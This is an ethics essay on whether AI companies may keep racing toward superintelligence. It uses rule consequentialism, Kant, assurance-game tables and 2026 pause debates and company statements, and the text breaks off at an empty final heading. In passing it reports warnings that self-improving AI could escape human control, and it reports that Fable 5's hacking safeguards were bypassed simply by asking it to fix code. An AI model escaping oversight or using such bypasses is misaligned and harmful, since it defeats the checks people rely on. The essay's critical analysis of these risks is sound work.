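Rule consequentialists usually allow exceptions to moral rules. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), the philosopher Brad Hooker argues that an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation grew up accepting it. Hooker takes into account the difficulty of teaching the rules, so the code can't be very complicated. But he thinks it would include a rule telling people to prevent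 disasters, even by lying or breaking a promise, because a society that never allowed lying would suffer some disasters that a lie could have prevented.

Extinction is the worst possible disaster, so a careful AI company might appeal to this clause. Nanda similarly argued that ordinary morality already has exceptions, such as consent to a risk and self-defense, and that risk reduction should be another.

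We can reply with Hooker's own test, which is to ask what would happen if nearly everyone accepted the exception, including reckless developers who think they are careful. Several AI companies now follow roughly this rule: "Don't build a machine that may kill everyone, unless you believe that building it will prevent a worse one." If the rule leads them into a race that endangers everyone, the best code wouldn't contain it. A general duty to prevent disaster might instead require a company to warn people or help to arrange a halt.

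The exceptions Nanda mentioned are also easier for other people to check. A hospital can produce a signed consent form, and witnesses can say who drew a knife first. The exception for AI companies would depend on each company's private estimate of how dangerous its work is compared with everyone else's.

Pace accepted that every rule has exceptions, so the prohibition need not be absolute. But the company that wants an exception shouldn't decide whether it applies. Saunders suggests that anyone facing such a decision should seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow, and should at least involve people without a conflict of interest. A company with a good case for building the technology could then present that case to people who would gain neither money nor power by agreeing.

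## Keeping a rule that others break

Several companies are already trying to build superintelligence, so a developer that refuses to build it now may be alone in refusing. Some good rules become dangerous when only one party keeps them, while other rules apply no matter what anyone else does.

People who worry about AI were divided over whether to help the least irresponsible companies win the race or to campaign for a pause or a ban, and each side was a little nervous that the other was crossing a moral line. In *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out where such lines come from.

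### Assassins, armies and bloggers

Alexander starts with the almost universally accepted rule that you shouldn't assassinate an elected leader, even one whose policies will kill thousands of people. A would-be assassin may be wrong about what will happen next. But even a brilliant forecaster who correctly predicts an orderly succession should hold back, because far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than are. If everyone who believed this about themselves acted on their forecasts, every leader would face constant assassination attempts, and the country would fall apart or become a security state.

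This suggests that we should act as if everyone were going to adopt our rule. But then Ukraine should apparently abolish its army, because if every country did that, there would be no more wars, and governments could spend the money on something better. If Ukraine did it alone, the result would be a disaster. This is a serious problem, since we make most moral decisions without knowing that others will do the same.

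Alexander next tries the rule that you shouldn't be the first to break a norm that generally works. In a world without armies, it would be terrible to create one and force everyone else to catch up, but Ukraine doesn't break this rule by having an army, because other countries already had them. Assassination remains wrong because it is rare and governments punish it. Alexander admits that it is hard to say when a norm has stopped working, and that people who want to break one will always look for signs that it has. There have been several attempts to kill President Trump, but Alexander doesn't think even a successful one would entitle Republicans to retaliate in kind.

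As a counterexample to this rule, he imagines finding a very effective charity and exaggerating its benefits on his blog so that his readers would give more. Nobody could seriously claim that there is a working norm against mild misinformation online, so he wouldn't be the first to break one, but he still thinks the exaggeration would be wrong.

Alexander ends up with a rule against doing anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so badly that following it would let your enemy take advantage of you. Under this rule, Ukraine can keep its army, because its enemies would certainly keep theirs. But Alexander can't lie on his blog, because other bloggers' lies aren't aimed at him, and he doesn't automatically lose to them by being honest. He finds the boundary hard to draw, though. If he lost 10% of his subscriptions to dishonest competitors, he thinks that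 wouldn't justify lying, but he doesn't know what percentage would, or whether any would.

### The camp guard

Alexander concludes that people who support the more careful AI companies aren't breaking a rule of this kind. If there was ever a norm against supporting an AI company, tens of thousands of employees and the investors who have put in hundreds of billions of dollars have thoroughly broken it. He concludes the same about the campaigners, whose critics worry about slogans and unsavory allies, because mass politics is already full of both.

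Alexander notices the awkward consequence that this reasoning would also let you become a concentration camp guard, since the other guards have already broken the norm against working there. The example comes from a Twitter poll on whether you would take the job if you expected to get away with being only 90% as brutal as your average coworker. He thinks that to turn it down, you would have to act as if everyone would follow your rule even though you know they won't, but then it is hard to see how Ukraine could keep its army.

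But the rule Alexander ended up with doesn't let you become a camp guard. It would be bad if everyone became one, so you could take the job only if refusing would let an enemy take advantage of you. That exception doesn't apply, because you don't lose to the other guards by refusing, just as an honest blogger doesn't lose to dishonest ones. Only the rule against being the first to break a working norm would let you take the job, and Alexander had already found that rule too weak to stop him from misleading his readers. Yet he relies on it to clear the supporters of AI companies of wrongdoing.

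The companies have a weaker case under Alexander's final rule. It would be bad if everyone built superintelligence, so a company has to show that its rivals would take advantage of it if it held back. It would certainly lose customers to them, but if Alexander may not lie to win back a tenth of his subscribers, lost business is a poor excuse for endangering everyone. The company may answer that a rival's system could kill us all, which sounds more like Ukraine's excuse. But an army can stop an invasion, and it is much less clear that one company's superintelligence would stop another's. So the exception covers the company only if its participation protects people, which its critics dispute.

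A guard is certain to brutalize people, while an AI company hopes to hurt nobody, so a defender of the companies could call the comparison unfair. The prisoners might also prefer the milder guard, and we would admire one who took the job to help them escape. But a guard who is 90% as brutal as the others still does most of what those running the camp want, and no camp can run without people willing to do that. AI companies also depend on people willing to work for them and fund them.

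### When others don't do their part

The idea of acting as if everyone would adopt your rule comes from Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he asks whether you could consistently will that everyone act on your maxim, meaning the rule you are really following, not whether the results would be bad if they did. He gives the example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he never will. The man's maxim works only as long as other people don't follow it, because if everyone short of money made false promises to repay, nobody would believe them.

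Ukraine passes Kant's test fairly easily. Its maxim is presumably to keep an army for defense as long as someone may invade, and every country could follow that maxim without defeating its purpose. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant wanted standing armies to be abolished eventually, but he accepted that citizens could train to defend their country. He also forbade countries at war to use assassins or break the terms of a surrender, because such acts would destroy the trust they needed to make peace.

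AI companies could learn from that last rule. A company that isn't ready to stop alone can at least avoid making it harder for everyone to stop together. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, for instance, it gave other companies a reason to doubt its next promise.

In 1797 Kant argued that you may not lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard suggested in 1986 that a rule this strict describes how to live among people who also keep it, and that we need other principles for dealing with people who don't, so that they can't exploit our honesty. John Rawls had drawn a similar distinction between strict and partial compliance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He devoted most of the book to strict compliance, although he acknowledged that the urgent problems arise when people don't comply.

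Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone who kept every promise when nobody else did would only "make himself a prey to others". But he thought such a person must still seek peace wherever there is hope of it, and be willing to lay down their weapons if others will too. In his view, anyone who breaks the rules when they could safely keep them wants war. By this reasoning, a company may race only as long as it can't rely on the others to stop, and it has to keep looking for a way to end the race.

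Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that when some people fail to do their share of helping those in need, it is unfair to require the others to do more than their own share. Many people find this too lenient. If two strangers see two children drowning and one stranger walks off, the other should surely try to save both children.

Murphy's principle doesn't help AI companies much, even if it is right, because it concerns duties to help people. We don't usually think that a factory may poison a river because nine others do, and a company's share of a rule against building superintelligence is likewise just not to build it. A company could fairly complain that it loses far more by stopping when its rivals carry on than when everyone stops. But that loss falls mostly on its owners and employees, while its work endangers everyone.

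### Everyone is the safest builder

Kant's test shows that the maxim "build if you believe you are the safest builder", like the borrower's maxim, defeats its own purpose when everyone acts on it. It is meant to have a careful company build superintelligence instead of a careless one. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that each leading company may think it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should keep going. If every company that believes this goes ahead, the careless ones will build superintelligence too.

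Imagine five companies whose systems would have a 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. If only the safest company built one, the risk would be 10%. If all five build because they think they are the safest, and each is equally likely to finish first, the risk is 20%, before counting the added risk from haste. The company with the 30% risk has followed the maxim just as faithfully as the one with the 10% risk. A rule to build only if you really are the safest would avoid this problem, but someone outside the companies would have to rank them.

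Dario Amodei would deny that Anthropic follows this maxim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that his "race to the top" means getting rivals to copy good practices, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

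This maxim does pass Kant's test, because companies that all followed it would copy each other's good practices. But they could all still be racing to build superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic's strategy draws its rivals into both races at once. He considers this a bad bargain, especially since Amodei admits that a company that isn't in the lead can still set a good example, though a less powerful one.

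### Universalizing a policy

Alexander's problem with Ukraine arises because he asks what would happen if every country took a single action, abolishing its army. We could ask instead what would happen if every country adopted a policy that also covers what to do when others don't cooperate. A country could promise to disarm if its neighbors do, refuse to be the first to build up its forces, and keep working for an agreement. All countries could disarm if they all followed this policy, and if only some did, those countries would still have armies to defend themselves.

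The equivalent policy for an AI company is to stop if the others stop, and to work to make them stop. If all the companies sincerely adopted it, the race would end. It also doesn't require a careful company to drop out while a careless one carries on, which is what Nanda objected to.

The part about working to make others stop is essential, because without it every company could wait forever for the rest and still be following the policy. A busy company will also be most tempted to neglect this part.

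But conditional policies can excuse too much. A camp guard who beats prisoners every day could say that he will quit if the other guards do, and that he often urges them to. Alexander could promise to be honest as soon as other bloggers are. Both policies would work well if everyone adopted them, so we should also judge them by what happens when most people don't. Alexander's lies would mislead his own readers without making anyone else more honest, whereas Ukraine's army protects Ukrainians. A conditional policy seems justified only when breaking the rule protects someone from the people who are already breaking it.

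### Two developers

Suppose there are only two companies, and both care only about avoiding a catastrophe. Each estimates the chance of a catastrophe as follows (the figures are invented).

| | The other company pauses | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 5% | 30% |
| We race | 20% | 25% |

If the other company pauses, we should pause too, because pausing makes the risk 5% instead of 20%. If it races, we should race, because racing makes the risk 25% instead of 30%. So there are two stable outcomes: both companies pause, or both race. In either case, neither company can lower the risk by switching alone, but the risk is five times as high when both race.

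Each company here would pause if it knew the other was going to, and races only because it fears the other will race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer only if nobody runs off after a hare. Axios called the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game a company would race even if it knew the other was going to pause.

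What we should do depends on how likely the other company is to pause. If that probability is *p*, then our pausing leads to a risk of

5*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 − 25*p*

per cent, and our racing leads to a risk of

20*p* + 25(1 − *p*) = 25 − 5*p*.

Pausing is better when *p* is more than 25%. If the other company pauses, we lower the risk by 15 points by joining it, and if it doesn't, we raise the risk by only five. Pausing can therefore be the better choice even when we think the other company probably won't pause.

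Trying to lower the risk as much as possible won't necessarily get the companies out of a race. Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) shows why with an example in which two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. If both press, they produce ten units of good. If neither presses, they produce six, and if only one presses, they produce nothing. When neither presses, each has done the best he could given what the other did, but they produce six units instead of ten. Similarly, two racing companies could both truthfully say that stopping alone would make things worse. Regan's solution is that each person should look for others who are willing to cooperate, then do their part in the best plan available to that group. This is close to the policy of stopping if others stop.

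#### Who is the careful one?

Each company thinks the other would be more dangerous racing alone, and they can't both be right. Suppose they agreed instead that the risk is 20% if only company A races and 30% if only company B does. Whatever A did, B would then lower the risk by pausing, from 30% to 5% if A paused and from 25% to 20% if A raced. A could work this out and would pause too, since that would lower the risk from 20% to 5%.

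If two companies wanted only to avoid a catastrophe, knew this about each other, and agreed on the risks, they would not race. Companies that do race probably disagree about which of them is more careful, distrust each other's motives, or want something besides safety.

Money and power can also turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a company values winning alone as much as a 16-point cut in risk. It will then treat racing alone, at a 20% risk, as if the risk were 4%, and prefer this to pausing together at 5%. Better information about its rival won't change that preference, so only a penalty for racing will make it pause.

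Amodei objects to thinking of AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice", because developers can reduce the risk by building carefully. Careful building would change the figures in the table. Two careful companies might each estimate the risk at 10% if both race, 8% if it races alone, 12% if only the other races, and 5% if both pause. Each should then pause only if the other is more than 40% likely to pause. Careful work makes a pause less urgent, but pausing together would still cut the risk from 10% to 5%.

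### Promises and inspectors

Inspectors reduce the risk added by trusting an untrustworthy company. If they could catch the other company soon after it broke its word, we could resume work having raised the risk by one point instead of five. Pausing would then be worthwhile if the other company were more than about 6% likely to keep its word.

A joint pause becomes less likely as more companies have to cooperate. If four other companies need to pause, and each independently has a 70% chance of doing so, the chance that all four will is 24%, just below the original 25% threshold. If each has an 80% chance, it is 41%.

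A conditional promise needs a trigger. Two companies that each promise to pause if the other does can both keep racing without breaking their word. They could fix this by agreeing on a date to pause. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests something similar for individual researchers, who would sign a conditional pledge on a website that checked where they worked. The site would publish how many people had signed but keep their names secret until the pledge took effect, so nobody would have to go first.

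In the two-company example, though, one company could end the race by stopping first, visibly and for good. The other would then have to choose between a 5% risk and a 20% risk, and would stop too. Companies that say they would pause if others did often add that pausing alone would achieve little. If they believed their rivals' similar statements, they would have much more reason to pause first.

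Companies have reasons to doubt that their rivals would keep to a pause. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly continues while the rest pause could take the lead. It adds that a credible pause needs rules for when it begins and ends, and someone to judge whether companies are following them. Ukraine's history shows that a promise may not hold without enforcement. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia invaded twenty years later.

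An absolutist will reject this reasoning. If building superintelligence is always forbidden, a company should pause even when it is certain that its rival won't. It should accept a 30% risk that somebody else causes rather than help create a 25% risk. An absolutist may also dislike the promise to stop if others do, since it suggests that the company is willing to continue if they don't. Grisez objected to nuclear deterrence for a similar reason, because he thought it was wrong to intend a wrongful act, even conditionally. Alexander calls this attitude the Early Christian Strategy, which is to do the right thing in every case, even if that means disarming alone.

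Pace doesn't have to go that far. The chance that a rival pauses can change, and a company known for keeping firm rules may raise it.

### What the companies said when campaigners asked

In September 2025, protesters asked Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, to commit to pausing if every other company did. According to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), when a Bloomberg journalist asked him in January about a collective pause, he replied, "I think so." Stop The AI Race (2026), a group led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, adds on its event page that he saw international coordination as one of the main obstacles. The group also says that Amodei told a Davos audience he would agree to a pause with Hassabis "right now" if coordination were possible. SFist (2026) quotes a weaker version from the same group, in which Amodei said that the two would "figure something out"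 if they were the only ones in the race.

On March 21, 2026, the group marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. It wanted each company's chief executive to promise publicly to stop developing frontier models if every other major lab credibly did the same, with independent auditors to check. exchange4media's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reports that Trazzi planned to get everyone to agree to the conditional pause first and enforce it afterwards.

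About 400 people joined a second march in July. One of them, Robin Sloan, praises the "elegance" of the demand in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) and writes that he wouldn't have joined a march against AI in general. After the first march, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* had said that such "hedged" demands could rally only so many people. The demand may make a poor slogan, but a company that refuses it can't use its rivals as an excuse.

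Financial Express reported in July that the companies had not directly responded. Anthropic had come fairly close in June. *When AI Builds Itself* says the company expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if there were systems to verify a pause and the other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is a forecast, not a promise, but it suggests that Anthropic thinks it is playing an assurance game.

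In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to slow down, though not to halt. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which would help verify any later agreement. The rest of the plan depends on other companies and governments. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the essay's general direction within nine hours of its release. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

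Two companies could not have stopped the race by themselves. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Amodei thought American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

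American law is another obstacle. Felstead explains that courts may treat an agreement between competitors to stop developing products as automatically illegal, however good their reasons. A company can legally pause by itself. Measures such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make a joint pause credible, but they would also help to prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. Congress could remove most of this problem by requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of ability.

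In November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Only the first reason disappears if everybody stops. The other two also count against a joint pause, so he seems less willing to accept one than Anthropic did in June, when it was discussing a temporary pause. The marchers had asked only for a promise to pause if everyone else does, and none of these statements is such a promise.

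## Building while asking to be stopped

Pace would want more from an AI company than a promise to pause if its rivals do. Pace called building a doomsday machine "a grave sin" and thought every company now in the race was committing it, but described two kinds of project that might be acceptable, and later changed "acceptable" to "only morally murky".

The first is a company that builds the technology while loudly telling the public that it may be building a doomsday machine. It asks people to shut down its whole industry and warns that if they don't, it will carry on and try to improve the outcome. Its message includes the line "you really should not let anyone do what I am doing", which Pace wrote in capitals. It must also put serious effort into lobbying and advertising for the shutdown.

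The second is a company that commits never to develop or release frontier capabilities. All its employees promise not to leave to do that work elsewhere, and the company uses its position to help the public understand that AI may cause extinction. Pace was unsure about this one because it might still draw too much investment into AI.

The second company seems easier to defend, since it never builds the dangerous machine, but it would be hard to run. Keeping models private isn't enough. Anthropic held back its Mythos models for months, but it had still developed them. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, planned to release nothing until it had built superintelligence, so it would meet only half of the commitment. The employees' promise would also be hard to enforce, because California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor.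 Anthropic's founders learned to build frontier models at OpenAI.

Pace thought that no current project looked even superficially like either of these. The argument that followed was mostly about the first.

### Price, consent or distrust

Nanda read the exceptions as a concession. If Pace would let somebody build a doomsday machine for a good enough reason, Nanda argued, the two were "just arguing over price" and would have to think about consequences to decide which reasons were good enough.

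Another participant, who was explaining Pace's view without endorsing it, thought Nanda had misunderstood. On that view, loudly announcing what you are doing is more like asking for consent than like having a good reason. The company has told people about the danger and asked them to stop the company, and if they don't, their inaction is something like permission. The company has also tried to follow a policy that would leave us better off if other companies adopted it.

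Nanda found this reasonable, especially the part about a policy for everyone, and was happy to hold Anthropic to that standard. Nanda was less convinced by the point about consent, because governments often don't act as well-informed citizens would want.

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, replied that Nanda had still not understood. He said Pace's main point was that you shouldn't trust your own analysis of the consequences when it supports crossing a moral line. He added that Pace did not believe you may build a doomsday machine as long as you ask first, and that the other participant had mentioned consent only as one example of a moral consideration that doesn't depend on consequences.

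These readings would permit different things. Suppose a careful company is confident that its participation cuts the risk of extinction from 30% to 26%. On Nanda's reading, it may build, and it should warn the public only if the warning does some good. If a loud warning would scare off investors and leave the field to worse companies, the company should keep quiet. On the consent reading, it has to warn people regardless, because they are entitled to refuse. If they refuse, it has to stop, even if that returns the risk to 30%. If they hear the warning and do nothing, it may go ahead. On Habryka's reading, their inaction doesn't justify going ahead, because other people's failure to stop a wrong act doesn't make it right.

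Nanda is right that Pace's rule has exceptions, but that doesn't always mean enough expected benefit can justify breaking a rule. A hospital won't let a surgeon skip the consent form because an operation is especially promising. Pace seems to think of the public warning in the same way, as a condition that no amount of expected benefit can replace.

Pace's position has a different weakness. If a company can't trust its own calculations, it can't trust its calculation that it should keep building after the public has ignored its warning. Asking to be stopped gives other people a chance to correct the company's judgment, but if nobody does, the company is relying on that judgment again. This may be why Pace called the project murky.

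### Whether the public can consent

A surgeon asks for consent from the patient whose life is at risk. An AI company that puts everyone's life at risk would need consent from eight billion people, and it couldn't exclude those who refused, as a drug trial can. If 99% of people agreed to the risk, the other 80 million would still have to bear it. About a quarter of the world's population is also under 15. Parents may consent to a risky treatment that their child needs, but we don't usually let them volunteer the child for a risk taken mainly for other people's benefit.

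If consent has to be unanimous, nobody will ever get it, and most public projects would be ruled out too. Governments build nuclear power stations near people who voted against them, and we mostly accept this because those people had a vote, can go to court, and can elect a different government next time. Perhaps a legislature could authorize superintelligence in the same way. But the United States has only about 4% of the world's population, so Congress can't represent most of the people it would endanger. And if the decision is a mistake, voters may not be alive to elect a different government.

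It is easier to justify refusing a risk on other people's behalf than accepting one for them. Congress has the authority over American companies that it needs to stop them, but it would need some authority from Kenyans to let those companies endanger people in Kenya, and it doesn't have that. A ban could leave Kenyans worse off if it allowed a more reckless developer elsewhere to win the race, but the US government would not be building the machine. So an AI company can properly ask Congress to stop it, even though Congress can't give it permission to continue on everyone's behalf.

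#### Silence

On the consent reading, public inaction is something like agreement. Philosophers have argued about this idea since 1689, when John Locke claimed that anyone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume answered in 1748 that this was like saying a man consents to a captain's authority by staying aboard a ship, though he was carried on asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

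Silence can be real consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons imagines a chairman who tells the board that next week's meeting will be on a different day and asks if there are any objections. Nobody speaks. Their silence counts as consent because they knew he was asking them, they had time to answer, objecting was easy, and nothing terrible would have happened to anyone who objected.

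Hardly any of this is true of a warning from an AI company. Many people won't hear it or won't believe it, there is no deadline for answering, and those who object can't make the company stop. Governments could, but Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives a reason not to read much into their silence. It compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. If governments are that slow, their failure to act isn't agreement. The comparison is also awkward for Anthropic, which is urging governments to act while building the technology it warns them about.

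When asked directly, people tend not to agree. In a 2025 survey of American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development to continue. A campaign group's survey is weaker evidence of what people want than a referendum would be, but it is better evidence than their silence. Samin doubts that people would be satisfied to learn that other companies were already endangering them, and thinks most would feel like rioting.

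They might answer differently if the company asked whether it should build superintelligence given that a more reckless rival will if it doesn't. A patient who agrees to surgery for fear of dying has still consented, so the danger from rivals wouldn't make the public's agreement worthless. But that agreement counts for less when the person asking is part of the danger, as when a gangster offers a shopkeeper protection. A company that asks only about its own participation also leaves out the answer that Pace's version puts first and many people would prefer, which is that nobody should build it.

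#### Carlsmith's view

Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic, but he thinks no private company should be able to impose a risk like this. Contractualists, who ask which risks people could reasonably reject, might accept a company that lowers everyone's risk, whereas Carlsmith's objection is about who should have the power to decide.

Someone can think a power shouldn't exist and still use it well while it does. A rich person who thinks taxes are too low can keep their money until the law changes, but we would expect them to support the change and would be suspicious if they paid lobbyists to prevent it. Likewise, a company that agrees with Carlsmith should be trying to get governments to take the decision away from it. This is close to the lobbying that Pace demands, and we can check whether a company is doing it, which we can't do for the consent of eight billion people.

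### What the companies asked for in 2026

Anthropic has done the most to meet the first part of Pace's condition, which is to warn people. In June it published *When AI Builds Itself*, which Fortune attributed to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They warned that AI might become able to design and build its own successors sooner than most institutions are prepared for, and that this could make humans more likely to lose control of it. As evidence, they reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. In one safety research project, two human researchers spent a week closing 23% of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one, while a team of Claude agents closed 97%. Favaro and Clark thought progress was unlikely to stall.

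The warning could still be louder. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September, Evan Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill all humans. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology for a living, found replies like this more shocking than the resignation. If this was news to him, most of the public can't have known. The company was more guarded. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said it had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". That is true, but nobody would take that phrase as a warning that AI could kill everyone.

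#### The requests

None of the companies has met the second part, which is to ask the public to shut the industry down. In a June post, Anthropic said it wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*). Many people took this as a call for a pause. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, disagrees in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. It is right about the wording, since Anthropic asked for the option to pause rather than for a pause. ControlAI compares the post to Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress that regulating AI was important. Two years later, OpenAI was warning that regulation would make America lose its lead over China.

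Other campaigners were more hopeful. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that AI companies were recognizing in public and in private that some kinds of development needed a pause or slowdown, and he offered to work with anyone who agreed (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Tools for pausing development are also worth having, because a government can't enforce a pause without some way to check that developers have stopped.

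The July open letter asked the US government to help developers "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree*, 2026). A copy of the signatory list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 entries as of July 28, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Amodei, Carlsmith, Hubinger and Nanda all signed, as did Coxon, who resigned about six weeks later. They disagree so much about whether to stay in the race that a letter they all signed probably doesn't ask for anything as drastic as a shutdown.

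Amodei went further in September and called on the industry to slow down. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes his view that even an extra year or two, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. He wrote that Anthropic had sought a middle way between building too fast and not building at all, and that he had become convinced the risks called for even more caution. He still objected that not building would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states. The company in Pace's example, by contrast, would tell people to choose not building at all.

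On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. That statement comes closer to Pace than a request for an option does. But under their proposal the companies would agree on the limits among themselves, whereas Pace's company asks the public to stop it.

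Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published the company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought it would push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. These objections are good reasons to look for a better measure, but they also show how far the companies are from a binding limit.

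#### The lobbying

The last part of Pace's condition is serious lobbying for a shutdown. Amodei can fairly claim to have lobbied for governments to have more power over his company. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he points out that he argued in June for letting the government block the release of dangerous models, when few politicians would consider the idea, and that people attacked him for it. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that he also gave $1 million to Public First, a campaign group that supports AI safety.

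Anthropic's draft bill for Congress shows what this power might look like. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, explained that the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, with support from an independent evaluator's assessment. The draft would also override state laws. Cimino said Congress should do this only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and he promised to revise the draft so that states kept more of a role, for instance in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. thezvi replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft's standard was nowhere near that strong.

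A forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, suggests that Anthropic's employees ask why the company is "consistently against" regulation that would slow everyone down. "Consistently" seems unfair, given Amodei's support for blocking dangerous models. Still, a court that can block one model at a time would do much less than a law that stops the industry, and Anthropic has not lobbied for such a law.

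OpenAI's record is worse by this standard. Brockman wanted limits in November 2026, but the year before he was one of the backers of the campaign group described in the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. Such industry groups have mostly opposed strict regulation.

### Being stopped

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. That Friday afternoon, eight days after the company had asked for the option to pause AI development, the White House imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to shut down both Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Amazon had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. The officials complained that when they called Amodei, he explained why he saw no need to shut the model down instead of shutting it down.

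Anthropic may well have been right about the facts. thezvi reports in *AI #173* that the trick amounted to asking Fable to fix some code, and that older models easily found the same weaknesses. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic called the problem "narrow" and announced on June 30 that it was making the model available again. It also asked for a shared framework that the government would apply consistently when judging such problems.

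A company that wants governments to shut down its industry needn't welcome every order to shut down one of its products. This order concerned hacking, applied to one company and didn't stop anyone from training a more powerful system. But Pace's company would presumably have asked for a broader order that covered its rivals too. The government also stopped a company in an afternoon, which makes it harder for companies to say that nobody can stop them.

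### The MisAnthropic statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a short statement titled "MisAnthropic". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 prominent signatories that day. They declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for regulation that suits it, and warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first".

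The charge of warning about AI while racing to build it would, alone, also condemn Pace's first project, which does both. Unlike Anthropic, Pace's company asks people to shut the industry down. The signatories could hardly have united behind that demand. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), they included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of developing AI faster, as well as people who want to slow it down. They could agree that Anthropic was hypocritical while disagreeing about whether it should stop warning or stop racing.

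Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, made a better argument, that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments. This applies well to Anthropic, which in February withdrew its promise to pause. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the center also alleges Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Amodei says Anthropic wanted a stronger SB 53 in California. Both could be true if the company opposed some provisions or earlier bills and supported others.

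Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about self-improving AI but boast to investors that it gives them a competitive advantage. According to Mint, Anthropic's filing for the share sale describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The filing is public, so Anthropic wasn't hiding this, but it presented the same process to the public as a danger and to investors as a reason to buy shares. Pace's company would have told both groups that somebody should stop it.

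#### Anthropic's defense

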